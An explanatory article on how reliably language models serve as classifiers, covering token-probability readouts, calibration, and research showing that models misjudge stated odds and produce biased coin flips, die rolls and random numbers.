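# How reliable language models are as classifiers: stated odds, counting and the order of answers

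## How a language model assigns probabilities to answers

A language model is a program that continues text. Many businesses use one as a classifier. They send it a document and a question with a fixed list of answers, and their software acts on the model's answer. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a support desk that receives the message "I was charged twice for my subscription. I need a refund today." Suppose the question is whether the customer wants a refund and the allowed answers are "yes" and "no". The model gives each answer a probability, called a class probability, and the software forwards the message to the refunds team if the probability of "yes" reaches a chosen threshold. For a different ticket, from a customer whose payouts kept failing, *What is Jev?* (Jevals, 2026) reports a class probability of 0.07 for "yes" on the refund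 question.

Many systems come with a default threshold of 0.50, which can fit a task badly. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, imagines a model that scores every faulty conversation 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate the two groups perfectly, but 0.50 would catch none of the faulty ones. The right threshold also depends on which mistakes are worse, as Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) illustrate with two examples in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*. A hospital screening records for possible deaths wants to miss as few as possible and will accept false alarms, whereas a team recruiting for a clinical trial wants nearly everyone it flags to qualify. They also tried to get this control from wording alone, by telling two small models that wrongly answering "yes" was the worse mistake. This should have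 raised the share of "yes" answers that were correct, but the share fell in three of their four tests and rose by one percentage point in the other. A threshold gives finer control than wording, provided the probabilities are informative.

### From token scores to a class probability

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores z into probabilities:

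p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the temperature T is 1, the formula uses the scores unchanged. Lowering T shifts probability towards the top-scoring token, which is drawn almost every time when T is near 0. Raising T makes the probabilities more even. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

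Training determines the scores. The model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, whose probabilities roughly follow how often one piece of text comes after another. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, or into a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This stage typically rewards whole responses for being helpful or correct, which doesn't require the token probabilities to keep following those frequencies. A base model and the assistant built from it can therefore give quite different probabilities for the same prompt.

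Take the refund question again, and suppose that only two tokens are possible: "Yes" with a score of 2.0 and "No" with 1.0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and "Yes" gets 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. A real vocabulary also has other spellings of both answers, and thousands of tokens that answer nothing:

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.49 |
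| "yes" | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.11 |
| "No" | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.18 |
| "no" | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| all others together | | 2.24 | 0.15 |

The probabilities of the spellings add up to 0.60 for yes and 0.25 for no. The last step is to renormalise by dividing by their total, 0.85, which gives yes a probability of 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71. These steps can change the decision. With a threshold of 0.50, a program that used only the probability of the token "Yes", which is 0.49, would not forward the message.

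Renormalising hides how much probability lay outside the allowed answers. If "yes" had a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.01, the renormalised probability of "yes" would be 0.67, even though 0.97 of the probability lay on other tokens. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore defines the raw and renormalised figures separately. Developers can reduce the problem by ending the prompt with fixed words such as "Final answer:" and choosing single-token labels, as *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) does. Blocking all other tokens, as Tahir (2026) does in *Build your own decision model*, guarantees an allowed answer but renormalises the probabilities in the same way.

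The result is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). With two tokens at T = 1, the log-odds of "Yes" are the difference between the scores, 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. With the spelling variants included, they are ln(9.04 / 3.72) = 0.89, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71. A fixed preference adds a constant to the log-odds. If a model's preference for "yes" adds 0.5 whatever the message, log-odds of 1.0 become 1.5 and the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.82, but log-odds of 4.0 become 4.5 and the probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.989. A preference for whichever option is listed first can work in the same way, distorting the probability most when the model was undecided.

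### Three readouts

A readout is a way to get a class probability or an answer from a model. The calculation above uses token probabilities. A tester can also ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to write its probability as a number.

When a model must answer immediately with "yes" or "no" at temperature 1, token probabilities and repeated sampling agree. A probability of 0.71 for "yes" produces about 71 yeses in 100 separate calls, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), here 4.5 percentage points. At a temperature near 0, all 100 calls return "yes", so the count shows only which answer was more probable. The estimate is also coarse when there are few calls. With four, the share of yeses can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

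A confidence figure that a model writes out is different from the probability it assigns to an answer, because the model generates the figure's digits as tokens, like any other text. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, points out that a model's probability of producing the words "90% confident" does not establish a 90% chance of being right. The figure can also depend on how the request is worded. A tester can ask for a single figure, for the two best candidates with a probability each, or for a full distribution that adds up to 1. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a full distribution forces the model to divide the probability between the favoured answer and its rivals.

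Models also tend to state certain round figures. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had the open model Qwen3-32B label a standard set of film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence. It gave only eight different values across the whole set, and more than half were exactly 95%, so there were few possible thresholds. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate, but reaching 98% meant moving to the next available value and setting aside 39.7%. The researchers then combined the stated figure with token probabilities, weighting each possible digit by its probability instead of using only the figure the model wrote. With this finer scale, 98% accuracy required setting aside only 28.1% of the answers.

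The confidence a model states in writing seems to draw on information that its token probabilities don't contain. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that activity inside the model Gemma, at the line break after its answer, explained a further 38% of the variation in written confidence once the answer's token probabilities were accounted for. It is unsettled whether written confidence is better than token confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier comparisons that reach conflicting conclusions, and shows that the ranking of the two can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same.

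### What prior reasoning does to a readout

Reasoning models complicate the token readout because they write an argument for the answer before giving it. The probability of answer a is then P(a | x, r), where x is the prompt and r is the reasoning. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the formula in this form, multiplying the token probabilities if the answer has several tokens. If the reasoning ends with "so the customer wants the money back", the probability of the token "Yes" will often be close to 1. If the reasoning reaches the opposite conclusion, it will be close to 0.

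The uncertainty has not vanished. It now lies in which reasoning the model happened to write, and recovering the overall probability means averaging over the possibilities:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

Suppose that a model's reasoning leads to yes in 70% of runs and to no in 30%, and that the token probability of "Yes" after the reasoning is 0.99 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The model looks nearly certain in any single run, but the average probability of "Yes" across runs is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. Counting the final answers of many complete runs estimates this average directly. The first-token probability before any reasoning measures how the model would answer without reasoning, so it doesn't solve the problem either.

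### Who can read token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can read the probability of every token. Companies that sell access through an API, an interface for other programs, disclose less. According to an article that O'Reilly republished, Google returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, too few for a task with many classes, and Anthropic has never returned any. One understandable motive for withholding them, according to the article, is that token probabilities make it easier to train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one, which is called distillation.

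According to the same article, OpenAI returns no token probabilities for its GPT-5 models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) rules out both token probabilities and custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop these settings for all GPT-6 models unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option, so they can return token probabilities, but only with reasoning off. Because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack it, testers of some of the strongest models have to sample repeatedly at the provider's fixed temperature or ask the model to write its probability as a number.

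In September 2026 the company TypeSafe launched Jev, which offers another way to get probabilities. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes it as taking in text and returning a probability for a yes/no question, a distribution over a list of options, or a score on a scale. OpenAI's Decisions API followed in October with the same three question types. TypeSafe has not published Jev's design, but Hume, who sent it 10,000 requests to work out how it is built, argues that it reads probabilities from the model's internal representations and was trained against real outcomes. If so, its figures are not ordinary next-token probabilities, and there is more reason to hope that they match how often the model is right, though this still needs testing.

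### Two senses of calibration

"Calibrated" has two meanings here. A model is calibrated to stated odds when its class probabilities match the chances that the prompt gives or implies. For example, if the prompt describes a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the model should give "heads" a probability of 0.60. A model is calibrated to accuracy when its confidence matches how often it is right across many answers, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

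A model can be well calibrated without matching the odds stated in a prompt, or the reverse. Suppose half of a set of prompts describe a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the other half describe a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and a model gives "heads" a probability of 0.70 for every prompt. Heads will come up in about 70% of cases overall, so the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but its probability is ten points off the stated odds on every prompt. Another model might give exactly 0.60 and 0.80 for the coins but label refund messages with 99% confidence and get a fifth of them wrong, which makes it badly overconfident about its own judgement.

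Researchers often summarise how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy as expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A low error doesn't necessarily mean that the confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Over four classification datasets, Merdjanovska and colleagues measured errors of 0.28 for Qwen3-32B's token probabilities, 0.24 for its written numbers and 0.30 for four repeated samples. Random numbers had a lower error than all three, at 0.22.

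Measuring accuracy also takes reliable labels. OpenAI advises developers to set thresholds using their own labelled examples, and Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, adds that they should first check that a stored label answers the same question and is correct. This can be hard to settle, since two careful people may disagree on whether a customer who complains of a double charge but never mentions a refund is asking for one. Coins, dice and letter counts avoid this dispute. A fair coin has a probability of one half, each face of a fair die has a probability of one sixth, and a short program can count the letters in a word. To test the effect of reordering the options, the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, because moving an option from first place to last should not change its probability.

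## Probabilities for events with stated odds

A bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and Tommy takes one out without looking. The chance that it is red is 99/197, or 50.3%. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave GPT-4o this story, stopping just before the colour of the marble, and the model assigned "red" a probability of 99.7%. That is 49 percentage points too high, even though the prompt stated how many marbles of each colour were in the bag.

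### The marble tests

Lovering and colleagues built three datasets of such problems. The largest has 165,000 problems about colours, which combine five short stories, 300 pairs of numbers and 110 ordered pairs of colour words. The second has 33,600 word problems that use similar numbers in other settings. In one, lightning strikes a tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars, and the text stops before naming the species. The third has 4,500 problems about a number picked uniformly from a short range. If the range runs from 2 up to but not including 5, the numbers 2, 3 and 4 should each get a probability of one third.

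The team tested 12 models. Eight were open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Gemma families, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests. The other four were OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. The team gave base models only the story, and also asked the instruction-tuned models to produce tokens with probabilities that matched the numbers in the text.

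Probability mass, one of three measures used to describe the results, is the total probability a model assigns to the allowed answers, counting spellings such as "red" and "Red" together. On the colour problems, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 for the base models, which often continued the story with something other than an allowed answer, and from 0.54 to 1.00 for the instruction-tuned models.

The second measure is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. The researchers call it the Wasserstein distance, a general measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. As they computed it, it is simply the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities:

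d = √Σᵢ (πᵢ − pᵢ)²

The distance is d = √(Σ(πᵢ − pᵢ)²), where πᵢ is the model's probability for answer i and pᵢ is the correct one. This formula reproduces the published values for the example with 51 and 98 items, where the correct probabilities are 51/149 = 0.342 and 98/149 = 0.658. A model that puts all its probability on the first answer is off by 0.658 on both, so d = √(2 × 0.658²) = 0.93. A model that puts it all on the second is off by 0.342 on both, so d = 0.48. When the two answers share all the probability, the distance is √2 times the error in either one, so a distance of 0.40 means an error of 28 percentage points. The measure doesn't renormalise, so probability on other words also counts as error.

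The third measure uses entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for an even split between two answers and 0 for complete certainty. Lovering and colleagues subtract the entropy of the correct probabilities from that of the model's. They call the difference relative entropy, though the term usually means something else in statistics. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the model concentrates its probability too much. In the example with 51 and 98 items, the entropy of the correct probabilities is 0.93 bits, so complete certainty in either answer scores −0.93.

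To put the distances in context, the researchers compared the instruction-tuned models with rules that involve no language model at all:

| Source of the probabilities | Distance, colours | Distance, word problems |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on the larger number, 30% on the smaller | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| A random split | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Best model | 0.30 (GPT-3.5) | 0.48 (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-27B) |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
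| Everything on the larger number | 0.47 | 0.44 |

Every model did worse than the fixed 70% rule and worse than random numbers. On the word problems, no model beat the rule of putting everything on the larger number. Some of the GPT models put only about half of their probability on the allowed answers to these problems, which adds to their distances. But on the colour problems, all four put nearly all of it on the two colours and still did badly. The wording of the stories doesn't seem to be the main cause either. The team tried 500 new introductions and 500 new stories on three of the models, and the distances mostly changed little, with the largest change being an increase of about 0.1 for one model.

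Newer models are not clearly better. In a follow-up to the study, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), Kensho tested models including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on 10,000 new examples each. GPT-4o remained the best. GPT-5.2 always favoured the larger number, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured whichever colour came first. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 results are for answers without reasoning, because these models return token probabilities only when reasoning is off.

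### Colour words, order and common numbers

Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3.1-8B both favoured purple whether it was the less or the more common colour, so they were not merely exaggerating the odds. For 51 purple and 98 white items, the correct probability of purple is 0.34, but Mixtral put practically all of its probability on purple and Llama put 0.69. When the researchers swapped the two colour words, the correct probability became 0.66, and Mixtral put 0.90 on purple and Llama 0.96.

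The effect of a colour also depends on its place in the sentence. Lovering and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 pairs of numbers, half of them with the larger number first. The model favoured purple in all 100 cases when purple came before white, but favoured the larger number in 99 when white came first. The pattern varied with the colours and the model. Most GPT models leaned towards the larger number, while several smaller models leaned towards the first or second option.

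The researchers also tested whether the models' errors were related to how common the numbers are in text. They counted how often each number appears in Dolma, a public training corpus of three trillion tokens, and compared the difference in frequency between the two numbers in a prompt with how far the model's probabilities were from the correct ones. On the colour problems, larger differences in frequency were associated with larger errors in all eight base models (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.71), but with smaller errors in the four GPT models (between −0.40 and −0.61).

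Frequency may not be the cause, however. Small numbers tend to be more common in text than large ones, so two numbers with very different frequencies are often very unequal in size. A model that always chooses the larger number is nearly right when the numbers are very unequal, while a model that splits its probability evenly is nearly right when they are close. The GPT models resemble the first and the base models are closer to the second, so such correlations could appear even if frequency had no effect.

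### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Base models and their instruction-tuned versions differ most in entropy. On the colour problems, the eight base models averaged 0.08 bits above the correct entropy, and their instruction-tuned versions averaged 0.43 bits below it. From base to instruction-tuned, entropy fell by an average of 0.50 bits for colours, 0.36 for word problems and 1.19 for number ranges. This left the instruction-tuned models with 47%, 42% and 55% of the correct entropy, respectively.

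The right entropy doesn't guarantee the right odds, because a 70/30 split in favour of the wrong colour has the same entropy as one in favour of the right colour. On the colour problems, the base models' distances from the correct odds (0.47 to 0.60) were mostly larger than those of the tuned versions, partly because the base models put so much of their probability on other words. The comparison is fairer on the number ranges, where the base models put 0.82 to 0.96 of their probability on valid numbers. Their distances there were 0.13 to 0.21, against 0.22 to 0.71 after instruction tuning. The most likely number received 28% of the probability in the base models and 66% in the tuned ones, compared with a correct average of 23%.

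Part of this difference could come from the prompts, because only the tuned models received extra instructions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model. They subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its tuned version, then added a percentage of the result to the base model. In Qwen2.5, the average probability of the favourite answer on five tasks with stated odds was 0.59 at 0%, 0.85 at 100% and 0.95 at 125%. For the first tuning stage of another model, OLMo-2, the corresponding probabilities were 0.40, 0.48 and 0.55.

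Jang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2 through every stage of its post-training. They compared its sampled answers with the stated odds using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after training on preferences between responses, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly outside the instruction format, had a distance of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned one. This suggests that the mismatch comes from post-training rather than from training in general, though the experiment can't isolate each stage's contribution because the stages build on each other. *The Illusion of Stochasticity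 in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in reasoning models. When asked for a random digit, base models gave fairly even probabilities, while the post-trained versions strongly favored certain digits.

Stating the odds can even make a model concentrate more of its probability on one answer. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between A and B, first without any odds and then with a request to give A 70% of the time and B 30%. The request should have produced log-odds for A of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Instead, the log-odds rose from 6.50 to 14.75, which lowered the probability of B from about 1 in 670 to about 1 in 2.5 million. The stated odds did affect which answer the model gave. When the researchers reversed them, it switched from answering A in all 200 calls to answering B in all 200.

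### Correct answers about probability

Models that fail these tests can often state the odds correctly. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution, it wrote 0.70 and 0.30. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) found that GPT-4.1 also stated the right chances for coins and dice in conversation. But when told to flip a fair coin, it gave "heads" a probability of 0.999, and when told to roll a fair die, it gave "4" a probability of 0.92.

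Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, compared the two abilities in ten open-weight models, all with post-training. They wrote about 1,300 scenarios in five families: dice, coins, a choice between two named options, a choice between lettered options, and medical statistics. Each scenario had an explicit version, with a multiple-choice question about a probability, and an implicit version, in which the same story stopped just before the outcome so that the researchers could read the next-token probabilities.

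One case concerns Sam, a hospital worker. The prompt gives the rates of three conditions among staff on surgical wards and among other staff, and adds that 18% of staff work on surgical wards. Sam's chance of each condition is a weighted average:

- burnout: 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%
- anxiety: 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.5%
- depression: 0.18 × 7% + 0.82 × 5% = 5.4%

When asked for Sam's chance of anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B gave the correct option, 11%, a probability of 99.96%. In the implicit version, the model had to complete a sentence naming the condition Sam was most likely to have, and it gave anxiety, the wrong answer, a probability of 99.08%. It then wrote out the calculation and got 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, but still concluded that anxiety was most likely because its first word had committed it to that answer.

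In the medical scenarios, most of the ten models usually answered the multiple-choice question correctly but seldom gave the most likely diagnosis the highest probability. The models also often favoured an unlikely result when they had partial information about a die and several results were possible, though every model favoured the correct result when the clues left only one.

Some of the implicit results were good, however. For a story about a single roll of a fair six-sided die, Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly equal probabilities to all six faces. But when the story mentioned one earlier roll, which has no bearing on the next, the model gave the earlier result either too much or too little probability. The models did worse with lettered options. When a person in the story chose at random between A and B, the ten models gave A a probability between 0.72 and 0.99. With six options, the range was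 0.24 to 0.79, while the correct value was 0.17.

### Learning the odds from observed flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, compared stating a biased coin's odds in the prompt with conveying them through examples. With no information about the odds, every model they tested favoured heads on average across 50 wordings, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". When the prompt stated how often the coin lands on heads, the base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly when the figure was 0% or 100%.

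Listing earlier flips worked better. Three flips brought the probabilities noticeably closer to the coin's real bias, and longer lists brought them closer still, but a gap remained even after 100 flips.

Bayesian updating provides a standard for how fast a prediction should move. Someone who doesn't know a coin's bias can express their starting view as a Beta distribution with two numbers, α and β, which act like imaginary heads and tails seen in advance. After k heads in n real flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is

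(α + k) / (α + β + n)

Suppose the starting view leans towards heads, with α = 7 and β = 3, which gives heads a probability of 0.70, but the coin lands on heads only 20% of the time. After ten flips with two heads, the prediction is (7 + 2) / (10 + 10) = 0.45. After 100 flips with 20 heads, it is (7 + 20) / (10 + 100) = 0.25. With a neutral start of α = 1 and β = 1, the predictions are 0.25 and 0.21. A biased start therefore causes large errors that shrink as the evidence grows. Gupta and colleagues think most of the models' errors come from poor starting assumptions, which the models update in broadly the right way.

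However, to fit the models' predictions, they had to multiply the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ at each new flip. Exact Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias has γ = 1, but the best fit was 0.88 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version. This limits the total weight of the evidence to about 1/(1 − γ) flips, which is about 8 for the base version and 2 for the tuned one. In the tuned version, the latest flip alone carries more than half of that weight. Some forgetting was reasonable because the coin in this test changed its bias after 50 flips, but two flips are too few to estimate any bias well. In Mistral-7B, tuning instead raised γ from 0.69 to 0.91.

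*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why listed flips have more effect than stated odds. The researchers measured how far a model's next-token probability moves when the information in the prompt changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the share of heads in a list of 64 flips by 10 points raised the probability of heads by 7.4 points, while raising a reported chance of heads by 10 points raised it by only 0.1 points. But when they asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred flips, the written answer responded to the reported odds and hardly at all to the list. This separation was weaker in larger models. In Qwen3.8-27B, both the token probability and the written estimate responded to both kinds of information.

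A larger model can still give evidence the wrong weight. If every bias of a coin is equally likely at first, then after 48 heads in 64 flips the probability of heads on the next flip is 49/66, or 74%. If 16 more flips include only four heads, the probability should fall to 53/82, or 65%. A model that gave the first 64 flips the weight of only 20 would predict about 53%. Li and colleagues estimated the weight that nine open-weight models, with up to 397 billion parameters, gave the first 64 flips. In their written estimates without reasoning, the models treated the 64 flips as 20 to 53 flips when the prompt listed them, and as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

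Reasoning largely corrected this. Three of the open models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and the 64 flips then counted as 58 to 67. Two leading proprietary models from 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also came close to 64. GPT-6 Sol gave totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of listed flips. These results are based on the numbers the models write, so they don't show whether the token probabilities have improved too. Outside researchers can't repeat the marble test directly on GPT-6 Astra because it returns no token probabilities.

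### Should token probabilities match the odds?

All these tests assume that a good model's token probabilities would equal the stated odds. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The prompt fixes the odds of each outcome. A blind draw from 98 blue and 99 red marbles gives red a chance of 99/197.
2. The next word reports the outcome of that draw.
3. The model's token probabilities are its forecast of the next word.

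If all three hold, the best forecast is the odds themselves, because base models are trained with a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If outcome i occurs with probability pᵢ, the average penalty is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which is smallest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. For Tommy's marble, a forecast of 50.3% red has an average penalty of 0.69. GPT-4o's forecast of 99.7% has an average penalty of 2.89, because the penalty is large in the half of cases where the marble is blue.

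Lovering and colleagues add a practical reason. An assistant that always recommends the same restaurant, out of hundreds that are equally good, does no visible harm in any one conversation, but over many it sends every customer to one place, perhaps because of something as arbitrary as the restaurant's name.

A model may be giving its best guess rather than reproducing the stated odds. If a coin lands on heads 70% of the time, always guessing heads is right 70% of the time, while guessing heads at random in 70% of cases is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Post-training often rewards correct answers, which favours putting all of the probability on the likelier option. GPT-5.2 always favours the larger number, which fits this explanation well. But the explanation doesn't account for answers that change when two colour words are swapped, or for choosing anxiety when burnout is likelier.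 Even where it works, the token probability is misleading as a class probability, because a value of 0.997 for red doesn't show that the draw was almost an even bet.

The other objection, which concerns the third premise, is that a mismatch with the stated odds is not necessarily an error, because a base model learns to predict text and writers don't choose their words at random according to those odds. If writers who invent a coin flip make it land on heads more often than tails, a base model that gives heads 70% may be predicting their writing accurately. The same could be true of a preference for the option mentioned first. The next word also need not report an outcome at all, as shown by the low total probability that base models give to the possible outcomes.

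How much force these objections have depends on the prompt:

| Prompt | Could a best guess be the right response? | Could the model be predicting how people write? |
|---|---|---|
| Lovering and colleagues, base models: a story about a random draw | No | Yes |
| Lovering and colleagues, tuned models: a request for matching probabilities | No | No |
| Mondal and colleagues, dice, coins and choices: a story about a random event | No | Yes |
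| Mondal and colleagues, medical statistics: the most likely condition | Yes | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues: a story about a coin flip | No | Yes |
| Jang and colleagues: a request for one random answer with stated odds | No | No |

The medical prompts ask for the most likely condition, so a model could rightly put all of its probability on burnout. The fair test is whether the model gives burnout the highest probability, and most models failed it. The stories about coins and marbles describe chance events, so a model cannot be defended as giving its best guess, but the objection about text still applies. That objection is strongest for base models, so the heads bias that Gupta and colleagues found is weak evidence of a fault.

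Lovering and colleagues and Jang and colleagues avoid both objections by telling the model outright that its probabilities or random answers should follow the odds. Even so, a model may be unable to set its own token probabilities on request, since post-training seldom rewards it for doing so. The failure would then be in control rather than arithmetic, which fits GPT-4o's ability to write down the same odds that its token probabilities contradicted. On the five tasks where Jang and colleagues asked for the distribution as written numbers, the total variation distance was at most 0.05. When a prompt states the odds, those written numbers are a much better source of class probabilities than the next token.

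## Coin flips and die rolls produced by language models

Some programs need random outcomes from a language model rather than written odds. For example, a simulated survey needs individual respondents, and a quiz needs its correct answers in unpredictable places. A program can use independent sampling, where it requests one outcome per call and the model has no memory of earlier calls, or batch sampling, where it requests many outcomes in a single response.

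Knowing a distribution is a different skill from drawing samples from it. Either answer to a single request for a fair coin flip is acceptable, so errors in sampling show up only over many flips. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested both skills in Llama-3.1-70B. A program simulated 100 flips of each of 11 coins, whose chances of heads ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The model judged whether each set of flips came from a coin with a given chance of heads, and was mostly right. The model then produced 100 flips for each coin itself. By the same test, these flips often failed to match the stated chance, except for coins that always land on the same side.

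### Early coin-flip tests

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 to flip a coin. Llama-3 answered heads in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. Even at a temperature of 1.5, only about 3% of its answers were tails. People also favor heads, though less strongly. When they make up a series of flips, over 80% start with heads.

Wording affects people and models differently. About 87% of people start with heads if the instructions mention heads first, and 67% do if the instructions mention tails first. A small Qwen model did the reverse, starting with heads 47% of the time when heads came first and 91% when tails did. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several newer models tossed a nearly fair coin when prompted in one language and almost always gave the same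 side in another.

### A larger test with 15 distributions

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, published in January 2026, Zhao, Du and Wang ran a much larger test of 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-pro. It covered 15 distributions, from a coin with a 70% chance of heads to curves with frequent extreme values. For independent sampling, they made 1,000 separate calls per distribution, each asking for one number. For batch sampling, they asked for 1,000 numbers in one response.

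With independent sampling, ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution, and the other, Llama-4-Scout, passed only on the coin. The models did somewhat better with batch sampling. The median model passed on one of the 15 distributions (7%), and the best, GPT-4o, passed on six (40%).

For distributions with separate outcomes, such as coins, a pass meant passing a chi-square test. This test compares the observed count O of each outcome with the expected count E:

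χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Take a die rolled 600 times, so that each face should come up about 100 times. These counts are invented:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die A, 600 rolls | 90 | 110 | 105 | 95 | 108 | 92 | 3.78 |
| Die B, 600 rolls | 20 | 60 | 150 | 250 | 90 | 30 | 380 |
| Die A, 6,000 rolls | 900 | 1,100 | 1,050 | 950 | 1,080 | 920 | 37.8 |

Zhao and colleagues used a threshold of 15.09, which the chi-square statistic for a fair die exceeds in only 1% of tests. Die A passes after 600 rolls and die B fails badly. For continuous distributions, the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative shares of two samples.

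The last row of the table illustrates an objection to the study. Die A has the same shares after 6,000 rolls as after 600, but now it fails the test because a larger sample makes smaller deviations detectable. With 1,000 coin flips, a share of heads about four percentage points from 50% is enough to fail, though a coin that far off might be adequate for breaking ties.

The size of the errors answers most of this objection. Zhao and colleagues also report the Wasserstein distance, in its standard form rather than the straight-line version used in the marble tests. For a coin, this is the difference between the observed share of heads and the correct one. A model that always gives heads on a 70:30 coin has a distance of 1 − 0.7 = 0.30. With independent sampling, five models scored 0.32, GPT-4o scored 0.31 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.29.

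A model that gave heads 40% of the time would also be 0.30 away, but it would be a strange coincidence if so many models did that. Gemma-3-27B also stayed at 0.32 at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.2, as it would if it never gave tails. The values just above 0.30 probably arose because the researchers compared the models with a random reference sample, in which heads may have come up slightly less than 70% of the time.

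Among the ten models that failed on the coin with independent sampling, the smallest distance was 0.12, which is too large to dismiss as harmless. Gemini-3-pro's failure with batch sampling is easier to dismiss, because its distance was only 0.04. A more lenient threshold of 0.5% changed none of the pass rates for independent sampling and only one for batch sampling, raising Kimi-K2's from 20% to 33%.

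### Favourite numbers

In April 2026, Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew 1,024 independent samples per distribution and found that models often favoured 7 and 42. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B chose 42 every time when asked to pick a number from 1 to 100. Jang and colleagues got 42 in 78% of calls for the same range. When they added "Do not pick 42", the model picked 37 in 52% of calls.

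Gu and colleagues suggest that these numbers are common in training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because base models learn from the same text but choose digits much more evenly. With reasoning off, OLMo3-7B-Think put 69% on 3 and 15% on 7, while its base model put between 6% and 14% on each digit.

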